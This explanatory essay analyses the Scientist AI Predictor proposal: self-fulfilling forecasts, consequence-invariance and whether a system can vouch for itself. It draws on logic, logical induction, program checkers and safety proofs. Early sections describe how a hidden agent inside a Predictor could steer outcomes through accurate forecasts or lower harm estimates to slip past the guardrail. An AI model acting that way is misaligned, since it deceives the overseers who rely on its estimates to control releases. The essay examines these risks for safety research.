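Engineers could easily break the last part of the requirement by accident. Suppose they release two versions for a month and keep the one with the more accurate forecasts. The first gives a dam a 30% chance of failing, so the owners repair it. The second predicts that a bank will probably collapse, so depositors withdraw their money and the bank collapses. The engineers keep the second version because it has the better record, and so they select a Predictor for a forecast that caused the outcome it predicted.

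Training may still include questions about consequences. It can penalise the Predictor for misjudging how many clinics would drop their liver tests after reading its answer, but it can't penalise or reward it because they drop them. Training judges each answer against the ideal posterior, which depends only on the prior and the fixed dataset.

A subtler problem arises when a training exercise includes the Predictor's own answer as a step in a chain of events. For example, the network might estimate the risk to a bank, simulate the release of that estimate, and predict what depositors would do. Ordinary training adjusts every earlier step to reduce the error in the final prediction, so the network could learn to give whichever risk estimate made the depositors' behavior easiest to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no training signal pass back through the released answer.

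In one design they suggest, the beliefs that explain the dataset are trained on the dataset alone, and the forecasts of consequences are trained to follow from those beliefs. A stop-gradient, which is a block in the training code, prevents forecast errors from altering the beliefs. They have not yet analysed whether this design satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

That definition involves swapping two futures throughout the model, where both futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior. Training that favors neither future will treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treated the original, whereas training that rewards the Predictor for bringing about one of them will treat the two Predictors differently.

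The 2026 paper gives a toy example with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward step equals the forecast that the system releases, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore equally accurate. A Predictor with a hidden preference for the number 5 could forecast 75% when the number was below 5 and 25% when it was above, which would steer the number towards 5 while keeping every forecast perfectly accurate.

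Consequence-invariance rules out the steering Predictor. Swapping up and down turns position 3 into −3, so the forecasts of an upward step at 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. The steering Predictor forecasts 75% at both, for a total of 150%.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that the protection is limited. A Predictor that steers the number towards zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and on whether the Predictor's language can express the swapped events, and the paper analyses neither question. The requirement also applies to the training process, and a half-trained network may well break the symmetry through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues add that the property would be difficult to confirm by observing a system's behaviour, and hope instead to build it into the training objective.

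### Whether self-interested answers can return

Self-exclusion was meant to leave a hidden agent no choice between equally correct answers. Putting the system's influence back into the model seems to restore that choice. There are two correct forecasts in the bank example and a range of them in the moving number example.

The reply is that the Predictor only estimates what would happen if the Scaffold released a particular figure, and the Scaffold then decides which figure to release. Each estimate has a single correct answer as long as the prior and the dataset do not rule the situation out. For the bank, the answer is 5% after an announcement of 5%, and 90% after an announcement of 90%. A hidden agent that wanted the bank to collapse would have to falsify one of these conditional estimates, which the training objective penalises.

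Bengio and colleagues also point out that the outcomes of released answers never feed into the training run that produced the Predictor, and that the Predictor keeps no record of past queries.

This is a good reply to the charge that the design rewards manipulation, but the Predictor's answers also have influence beyond the figures users see.

The user never sees the 0.0015 in the guardrail example, but it helps determine whether they get an answer, so a hidden agent could gain by lowering a few such estimates. Training would discourage this only if it tested such estimates well. The 2026 paper requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to harm questions like those used by the guardrail. Most of these questions have no observed outcome, so training would have to rely largely on whether the estimates fit the Predictor's other beliefs. LawZero has not yet shown how well that works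 in practice.

Developers could also select for consequences more slowly, across several training runs, even if each run obeyed the rule. This would happen if they abandoned a design after some embarrassing forecasts and kept another whose forecasts had come true. This selection is far weaker than training, which makes many small adjustments, but the bank example suggests that it could favor the wrong designs.

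Training might also produce a Predictor with goals without ever rewarding them. The paper's safety theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of this, given certain assumptions about how rare dangerous Predictors are. LawZero notes that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. It is now researching such agentic systems. An estimate of 0.0012 when the right figure was 0.0015 could easily be an honest mistake, and the guardrail would still release the answer.

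Outside researchers appear to have published little about the 2026 paper, and the main follow-up comes from within the programme. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, repeat that the Predictor can forecast a change without being rewarded in training for causing it, but they place the Predictor among other safeguards. For example, when an AI agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor estimates whether it will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Independent verifiers and conventional software controls provide further evidence before the patch is applied, and the surrounding software can request a different plan or refer the decision to a person. In the original paper, the guardrail rule determines whether to release the Predictor's answer from the Predictor's own two estimates and a fixed threshold.

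## The view that a system cannot vouch for itself

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of the harm its answers would do. Sceptics think this is a mistake, because a system that is wrong about the world may also be wrong about itself. Part of their argument uses only Bayes' rule. The rest draws on philosophers' work on circular reasoning and on theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself.

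### What a favourable answer is worth

In a made-up example, a developer has trained 1,000 Predictors. Of these, 900 are reliable, meaning that their answers are usually close to the ideal posterior, and 100 are not, but nobody can tell which are which. The developer asks each Predictor for the probability that it is reliable and counts anything above 90% as a yes. The yeses come to 855 from the reliable Predictors (95% of them) and 90 from the unreliable ones (90% of them).

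A yes therefore comes from one of 945 Predictors, 855 of which are reliable, so the user's trust rises from 90% to about 90.5%. A no comes from one of 55, of which 45 are reliable, so trust falls to about 82%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of reliability start at 9 to 1, and each answer multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often reliable and unreliable systems give that answer:

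after yes: 9 × (0.95 / 0.90) = 9.5

after no: 9 × (0.05 / 0.10) = 4.5.

A system's claim to be reliable is evidence only to the extent that an unreliable system would be less likely to make it. If 95% of reliable systems make the claim but nearly all unreliable ones do too, it is weak evidence.

A user can therefore learn more from a system's admission that it is unreliable than from its assurance that it is reliable. When nearly every system answers yes, the likelihood ratio for a yes must be close to 1, but the ratio for a no can take almost any value. In this example, though, a no is weaker evidence of unreliability than it sounds, because most of the Predictors that give it are reliable.

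The table keeps the first two figures fixed and varies how often unreliable systems answer yes.

| Unreliable systems that answer yes | Trust after a yes | Trust after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 32% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 47% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 82% |
| 100% | 89.5% | 100% |

In the last row, a yes lowers trust slightly and a no proves that the system is reliable. That would happen if every unreliable system contained a hidden agent that always answered yes, while honest systems sometimes answered no. A cleverer agent would answer no 5% of the time, as honest systems do, and then neither answer would change the user's trust.

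Asking the Predictor again doesn't help much. It is stateless, so the same query should produce the same answer. Rewording the question ten times would produce answers that are far from independent, because they all come from one network. Even ten independent yeses, at the original rates, would raise trust only to about 94%.

An unreliable system would often answer yes because it can repeat its original mistake when it assesses itself. Consider the network that gave a drug a 3% probability of causing liver failure because it failed to connect two records that would have justified 20%. If a user asks whether the ideal posterior is below 5%, the network has to connect the same two records to answer correctly, so it will probably answer yes. An unreliable system could answer no if, for example, the new wording leads the Explainer to propose different intermediate statements, but the user can't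 count on that.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he will claim to be honest either way. In this extreme case, the man's answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

### Circular reasoning about a source

A track record seems better than a bare assurance, but its value depends on who checks it. The American philosopher William Alston considered how people could show that sense perception is reliable. They might collect a sample of beliefs they had formed by looking and count how many were true. To find out which were true, though, they would have to look again. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular, because people who offer its premises are already relying on their senses. It isn't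 circular in the ordinary logical sense, since its conclusion doesn't appear among its premises.

Jonathan Vogel, another philosopher, gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does this for weeks without ever looking in the tank, finds that the gauge has never been wrong, and infers that it is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and thought it obviously illegitimate, even if the gauge happens to be excellent.

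Developers could easily end up checking a Predictor's estimates against its own answers. Suppose it has given each of 1,000 drugs a 3% chance of being toxic. If developers test those estimates by asking it how many of the drugs are toxic, a consistent Predictor will give an expected total of 30, the sum of its separate estimates. Its record will look perfect whether the true number is 30 or 300.

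In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects many theories of knowledge. If a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable, they can use that knowledge to establish its reliability, which seems too easy. But if they must establish its reliability first, they need a second source to check it, a third to check the second, and so on. Eventually they run out of sources, and so they know nothing.

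This choice is hard for perception because people have no substitute for their senses. But Roxanne can check her gas gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, and a developer can check a Predictor's answer about a drug trial by waiting for the trial to finish. The problem comes back when nobody can check the answer by other means, which is also when a Predictor would be most useful.

### Two replies in defence of circular support

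Alston thought that circular arguments could still justify their conclusions. If perception is in fact reliable, people are justified in believing what they see, and a track record built from what they see can justify them in believing that perception is reliable. They don't need to establish its reliability beforehand.

This reply fits reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliabilist can say that Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable, so the belief they produce is justified. This may sound odd, but the philosopher James Van Cleve argued that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, so the alternative may be to give up most of what people think they know.

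Both replies concern what follows if the source is reliable, which a user deciding whether to trust a Predictor doesn't yet know. Alston saw this problem and complained that the argument offers "a stone instead of bread", since a believer in crystal balls could also say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record will show that it is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests separating two senses of "showing". In the first, a person shows something by having a good argument with justified premises, and a circular argument may qualify. In the second, a person shows something to an audience, and an audience that doubts the source will also doubt the premises. A regulator deciding whether to allow a Predictor into hospitals is such an audience.

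Circular support is weakest when there is already a specific reason for doubt. Suppose an audit finds that the pipeline stored thousands of manufacturers' claims as facts. The finding undermines every answer that might depend on those records. That includes the Predictor's answer to whether the mistake matters, so that answer can't restore the lost trust. However, this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she doesn't know whether her gauge works but has no particular reason to doubt it.

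### Tests that the source could not fail

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum traces the fault to the design of Roxanne's test, which could support the gauge but could never count against it. He calls such a test a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. Let p be the statement under investigation, for example that the gauge is reliable.

1. Before the investigation, the investigator has no justification for believing p.
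2. The investigator knows in advance that it will not end with justification for believing that p is false.
3. The investigator knows in advance that if p is true, it will end with justification for believing p.

He illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king then spends an evening listening to convincing stories, as he knew he would. The stories are true, but it would be absurd for the king to treat them as confirmation of what he had heard.

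Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and objected that a person who checks whether they are conscious can't get the answer no, yet surely knows that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet the first condition, because anyone able to start the check already has justification for believing they are conscious. The check therefore never moves them from ignorance to knowledge.

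A no-lose investigation can't make a claim more probable. The king was certain to hear convincing stories whether or not the rumour was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. More generally, if one possible result would raise a probability, some other possible result must lower it. In the example of the 1,000 Predictors, the average trust after asking, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 0.945 × 90.5% + 0.055 × 81.8%, which is the same 90% as before. Titelbaum makes this point about justification, where the same rule doesn't follow automatically.

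He also describes ways a theory of knowledge could rule out no-lose investigations. One is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. If Roxanne finished her readings and still lacked justification for trusting the gauge, she would notice. She knew beforehand that a reliable gauge would have given her that justification, so she could conclude that the gauge was unreliable. Her test could therefore have counted against the gauge.

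For a Predictor, this would mean that its faults show up in its answers, and some do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if human vision failed at random, people would notice, because their visual beliefs would constantly contradict one another. Likewise, a Predictor with random errors might give 3% to "the drug causes liver failure" and 80% to "the drug does not cause liver failure". The two should add up to 100%, so anyone can see that something is wrong.

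Systematic faults are harder to detect. If no hypothesis covers the gene variant that makes a drug dangerous, the Predictor's answers about the drug may be perfectly consistent and still all be misleading. A consistency check can therefore catch some faults but not others, and the ones it misses would mislead every user in the same direction.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Mathematical logic has an exact version of this problem. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions, and it is consistent if none of its proofs ends in a contradiction. Consistency is a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent theory of the usual kind can prove every statement.

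Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. Let T be a theory whose axioms a computer can list and which includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let Con(T) be the statement, translated into arithmetic, that T is consistent. The theorem states:

if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

The proof starts by encoding proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements about arithmetic. One can then write a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because checking a finite proof takes only arithmetic. But G implies that T does not prove G, so T would contradict itself. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

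The last step is to carry out this argument within T. T proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. The statement "T does not prove G" is equivalent to G, so if T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

This is an extreme case of the argument from likelihood ratios. A theory of this kind proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. A proof of its own inconsistency, however, doesn't establish that it is inconsistent. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is the theory that adds to it the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", yet this second theory wrongly proves its own inconsistency.

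Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", and an arrow for "if ... then". Löb's theorem applies to the same theories and states:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves this, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

The derivation uses a sentence ψ, built in the same way as G, for which T proves

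ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ as well, because it can check its own proofs. So it proves φ. T can verify this reasoning, and therefore proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining the two gives □ψ → φ.
3. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves ψ.
4. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Gödel's theorem follows if φ is a contradiction, because □φ → φ then amounts to Con(T).

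Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for an AI agent that builds other agents like itself. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Imagine a controller that opens a dam's floodgates only after proving in T that doing so is safe. It must decide whether to hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't foresee every flood, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the new controller proves safe really is safe:

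□(action a is safe) → action a is safe, for every action a.

By Löb's theorem, if T proved this guarantee, it would also prove that every action was safe, including flooding an occupied valley, so a sound theory can't prove the guarantee. The old controller would have to check the new one's decisions individually, which defeats the purpose of a faster successor. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference article, calls this the Löbian obstacle.

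The old controller can avoid this problem by using a stronger theory than its successor's, with the successor's reliability as an extra axiom. The successor must then use a stronger theory than the next controller, and so on, so each generation can prove less than the one before. The theorems only prevent the system from endorsing its own proofs as a whole. They don't cast doubt on individual proofs, which an outside verifier can still check line by line.

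### What changes when the system gives probabilities

These theorems do not apply directly to a Predictor, because it returns probabilities. A system can give 99% to the statement that its proofs are sound without proving anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents could trust their successors, but the paper sketches some first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

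Paradoxes can still arise if a system knows its own probabilities exactly. Let R(φ) be the probability that the system gives to φ, and consider the sentence "R gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the system gives it a probability below 50%, the system knows the sentence is true and should have given it 100%. If it gives 50% or more, it knows the sentence is false and should have given it 0%. No probability is therefore consistent. Scientist AI's layered language blocks this paradox.

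Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out in 2013. Their system knows its probabilities to any desired precision short of perfect. For all fractions a and b, it satisfies

if a < R(φ) < b, then R("a < R(φ) < b") = 1.

The paradoxical sentence then has a probability of exactly 50%. The system is certain that this probability lies between 49% and 51%, and between 49.9% and 50.1%, but it never becomes certain whether the probability is below 50%. It gives that a 50% chance, as the sentence requires.

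MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent theory of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. The loophole is limited because its proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute one, as Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged.

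The difficulty that Gödel found reappears when the system assesses the rule itself. The system can satisfy the rule, and it can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. But according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, it can't assign any positive probability to the claim that it both is coherent and satisfies a version of the rule stated in its own language.

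Self-endorsing sentences show another gap between consistency and truth. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse sentences such as "This sentence is probably true". If "probably" means that the system gives the sentence a probability above 50%, then giving it 100% makes it true and giving it zero makes it false. Either answer is therefore consistent and correct, as with the forecast about the bank. Titelbaum gives a mechanical example, a dashboard light that reports whether all the dashboard lights, including itself, are working. It is hard to say what would make such a report reliable.

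Bengio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking about the ideal posterior for a different statement, such as the one about liver failure. A statement about its own ideal posterior could bring the paradox back, so the designers would have to exclude such statements, just as the layered language already excludes statements about released answers.

### Self-trust in logical induction

Logical induction is the most developed theory of a system that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Uncertainty about such statements is the same kind that separates a Predictor from its ideal posterior. The paper includes an algorithm, which the 2013 result lacked.

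The theory compares probabilities to prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which gradually reveals what the shares are worth. A logical inductor is a system that sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if a computer can run it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

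L_n(φ) is the inductor's probability for φ on day n. The introspection theorem is about sequences of statements, one statement φ_n for each day, that a computer can generate efficiently. Given two bounds, the inductor's probability for "L_n(φ_n) lies between these bounds" approaches 1 over time if L_n(φ_n) lies clearly between them, and 0 if it lies clearly outside them. So the inductor eventually has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

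Garrabrant and colleagues tested this idea on a daily version of the earlier troublesome sentence, "On day n, the inductor gives this sentence a probability below 50%." Its probability converges to 50%. The probability acts as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true, so traders would buy and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 50 cents, the share would be worthless, so they would sell and push it down. The price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on. If the threshold in the sentence is 80%, the probability converges to 80%.

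Further theorems cover the inductor's predictions of its own future probabilities. The probability it gives a statement today approximately equals its current expected value for the probability it will give on a later day, so today's probability already reflects any increase it can predict.

That alone would be a weak form of trust. Imagine a forecaster who gives a claim 50% today and expects to give it 90% tomorrow if it is false and 10% if it is true. Tomorrow's average is still 50%, but the forecaster clearly has no faith in tomorrow's judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, uses a case of this kind to explain why a separate self-trust theorem is necessary. Roughly, that theorem states

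L_today(φ | L_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the last symbol means "at least p, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If the inductor learned that it would later give φ more than 90%, it would give φ at least about 90% now.

The inductor's self-trust is only rough because exact self-trust would fail for some sentences. Suppose φ is the sentence "the inductor will later give this sentence a probability of 50% or less". If the inductor learns that its later probability for φ will be above 50%, it should conclude that φ is false. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that fades in gradually near p. As a result, the inductor knows its later beliefs only to limited precision, much like in the 2013 solution.

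Logical inductors also come close to the kind of self-trust that Gödel's theorem rules out for proofs. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor built on it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length a computer can compute. Its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length stays strictly between 0 and 100%, however long it runs. The inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories that come in an easily generated sequence, often well before anyone could find the contradictions. Its confidence is therefore more informative than that of a program that assumes every theory is consistent until someone refutes it.

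### Why self-trust does not prove safety

These theorems answer the claim that any system that assesses itself must fall into paradox, but they give much less support to self-certification. Every logical inductor eventually acquires this self-trust, because it follows from the definition. Discovering that a particular inductor trusts its later beliefs therefore does not help a user tell whether it is good or bad at the task, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Similarly, an ordinary Bayesian reasoner expects its future beliefs to average out to its present ones, however mistaken its prior is.

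The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its probabilities on any finite number of days. Engineers could set its probability for "this system is safe to deploy" to 100% on each of the first million days, and all the theorems would still hold. The theorems give no useful bound on how long good behaviour takes to appear, so a developer who has to decide this year can't rely on them. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

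The theorems also don't guarantee accuracy on any one statement. They apply to infinite sequences of similar statements, over which mistakes become rare or small. Deploying a system may be a single decision with no close precedents, so the guarantees may not cover it.

Another difference is the source of feedback. An inductor has reason to trust its later mathematical beliefs because the slow process keeps proving theorems, and traders who bet against them lose money. Questions about the world, such as whether a drug harms carriers of an unstudied gene variant, often get no similar feedback. If today's model and tomorrow's both omit the variant, the system can correctly predict that its answer will stay the same even though that answer is wrong.

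Accurate beliefs are only part of safety. A system could estimate its own probabilities perfectly and still give a correct answer that leads clinics to drop their liver tests. If the system contained a hidden agent, that agent would benefit from knowing accurately what the system was going to believe.

The accuracy argument for Scientist AI has a similar gap between accuracy in the long run and accuracy on a particular query. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of epistemic caution as a confident answer that the ideal posterior doesn't support. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it answers below 5% when the ideal posterior is above 10%, or above 95% when the ideal posterior is below 90%. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero, assuming that training brings the Predictor close to the ideal posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive.

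They add that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. The answer of 3% for the drug, when the records justified 20%, is one example.

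## The view that self-assessment is useful when others can check it

People who don't trust a Predictor's claims about its own reliability can still use its help to test that reliability. If someone claims that 8,633 is not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying them, without trusting the person who made it. On this view, a self-assessment is useful if the system supplies something that others can test and the system can't influence the result.

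### Checking an answer without trusting the program

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a classic example in 1977. A program multiplies two square grids of numbers (matrices), A and B, and returns a grid C. To check that C equals AB, a user picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For grids with 1,000 rows, each trial takes three million multiplications, while computing the full product by the standard method takes a billion.

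Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is the column (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the user sees the error. The column (1, 1) also reveals it, because the second entries are then 93 and 94. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't reveal it, because they multiply the faulty entry by zero. A random trial therefore misses this error half the time.

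No error can escape more often than that. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, d, in some column j. Fix every entry of r except the one in position j. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes one of the numbers in Dr by d, so that number can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Each trial misses with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss with probability at most

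(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576.

A correct product always passes, so passing 20 trials multiplies the odds that the product is correct by more than a million. With the 1,000 Predictors, a yes multiplied the odds of reliability by about 1.06. Freivalds's check works even against a program built to deceive, as long as the user picks r after receiving C. A program that knew r beforehand could put its errors in the columns of C that r multiplies by zero.

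In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checkers. A checker receives a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. It almost always accepts if P is correct on every input, and almost always reports a fault if P gives a wrong answer on x. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either, so its acceptance is evidence only that the answer on x is correct.

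Sometimes the checker needs only the program's own answers. Suppose P decides whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points, and it has answered that G and H differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names, and asks P whether the result matches G. If the networks differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker chose G. If they are identical, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so P can be right only by luck, half the time. The chance that P is right in all twenty rounds is then again less than one in a million.

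Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further in 1990 with self-testing, which estimates how often a program is wrong. Suppose P should multiply numbers by 7 and keep the remainder after division by 101. The correct function f obeys f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), again keeping remainders, so a tester can check whether P obeys this rule for random x and y. If P nearly always does, then on nearly all inputs it must match some function that always obeys the rule. But a program that multiplies by 8 also passes every time. To tell the two apart, the tester needs one outside fact, that f(1) = 7, and can then check whether P(x + 1) = P(x) + 7.

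A program that passes can help correct its own mistakes. The user computes P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r instead of P(x). If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, this result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an x on which P always fails. The majority of five such results is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

These methods assume that P has no memory of earlier questions, which is true of the Predictor. They also need an equation that links the correct answers to different questions. Arithmetic has many such equations, but no equation links the toxicities of two drugs chosen at random.

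Where a checker exists, it partly resolves a common complaint about neural networks. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a device that multiplies by looking up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Worden argues that however many tests the device passes, nobody can trust its next answer without a theory of how it works, and that the same is true of a large network. But a user who can check each product as it arrives doesn't need a theory of the table.

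### Models that prove their answers correct

Program checkers are closely related to interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier by answering its questions. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) explains that a useful interactive proof system needs completeness, meaning the prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and soundness, meaning the prover can't convince the verifier of a false one.

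Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small language model to act as the prover. A human writes the verifier V and proves that it is sound. For every input x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover P,

Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s,

where s is a small error rate. This covers provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how V works. If a model convinces V on a fraction β of inputs, at least β − s of its answers are correct.

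The model's task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 240 and 46, say, it should answer 2 and add the numbers −9 and 47, because

(−9 × 240) + (47 × 46) = 2.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 2 divides both 240 and 46. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 2, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. A wrong answer therefore can't pass, so s is zero.

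A version of the model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs could prove 60.3% of its answers, and rewarding it for further accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. The best version, which also saw some intermediate steps of the calculation during training, was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.0% of the time. In the other 2.6% of cases where it was right, it gave no valid proof, so a user who accepted only proven answers would have discarded a correct one.

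This is a much stronger guarantee than a high average score, because it applies to the particular answer the user receives. But each ability needs its own hand-written verifier, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each one. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Whether a drug causes liver failure is not such a problem, because the answer depends on how patients' livers respond to the drug.

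Whether 3% is close to the ideal posterior, however, is a mathematical question. If there are only two hypotheses, anyone can check the answer by redoing the calculation. But Scientist AI uses an enormous family of causal models, so a proof would have to bound the combined influence of all the models the proof leaves out, and it isn't clear that a short one exists.

A proof about the computation is easier to get. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes protocols that let a weak computer check that a powerful but untrusted one has done a calculation correctly. The main obstacle had been the extra work the powerful computer must do to prove its result, which Thaler reduced to a constant multiple of the original calculation. A hospital could in principle use such a protocol to confirm that a provider had run the Predictor and not a cheaper model. It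 would then know that 3% was the Predictor's answer, but not whether 3% was a good estimate.

### Safety proofs and what they assume

In 2024 a group led by David Dalrymple, which included Bengio, proposed requiring proofs about what an AI system will do. Developers would write down a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a specification of acceptable outcomes, and the system could act only with a proof that it will meet the specification within that model. An AI could find the proof, which is the hard part, and ordinary software could check it line by line. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the software checks each proof without assuming that the AI's proofs are sound in general.

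A checker of this kind will reject some safe systems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that behaves in a certain dangerous way while letting all the others run. A rule of "no proof, no permission" blocks all the dangerous programs, but it also blocks every safe program that nobody has proved safe. That seems acceptable for a dam controller, though perhaps not for a general assistant.

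The weak point of such a proof is its model of the surroundings. Suppose an AI proves that its controller will never let a reservoir overflow, assuming that at most 800 cubic metres of water flow in each second (the figures are invented). If a storm brings 1,000, the valley can flood even though the proof is valid, because the assumption was false. The proof also assumes that the gauges are accurate and that the gates open on command. An engineer could ask the Predictor how likely the inflow is to exceed 800, but a proof checker can't verify the answer, so the engineer would have to trust the Predictor.

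*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives a small example of both the strength and the limit of such proofs, using trained network components that answer questions by following chains of statements. It proves that 23 of these components answer correctly for chains of any length, as long as the statements don't form a loop, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The same method rejected a component that had answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when it ran until it settled. In use, the model takes that component's output earlier, when it is still wrong on chains of four or more statements. However, the proofs take the components' inputs as given, and only measurement can establish how accurately the language model reads the text that produces those inputs.

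The assumptions may also contradict one another, in which case a checker will accept a proof of any claim, including a false one. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a study of how to detect malicious code hidden by a compiler, guards against this by having software search for an example in which all the assumptions hold. The software found one for each of the study's three proofs. These were trivial examples with only two objects, which is enough to rule out a contradiction but doesn't show whether the assumptions are true of real compilers.

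For many questions about deployment, the model would also have to include people. Worden argues that AI affects social life as much as the physical world, so a guardrail that models only physics would miss much of the harm. A proof that releasing the 3% figure is safe would need an assumption about whether clinics keep testing patients' livers. Worden wants this model built from conventional software so that engineers can prove things about it, but nobody has equations for how clinics behave that are comparable to those for water.

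### Contradictions between forecasts

People can't prove most forecasts, but they can check whether forecasts contradict one another. Suppose a system gives 60% to "The dam will fail within ten years" and 50% to "The dam will not fail within ten years". The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 110%, so people can tell, without waiting ten years, that at least one is off by five points or more.

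A gambler could profit from the mistake. The gambler sells the system one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the dam fails, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The gambler collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the dam fails.

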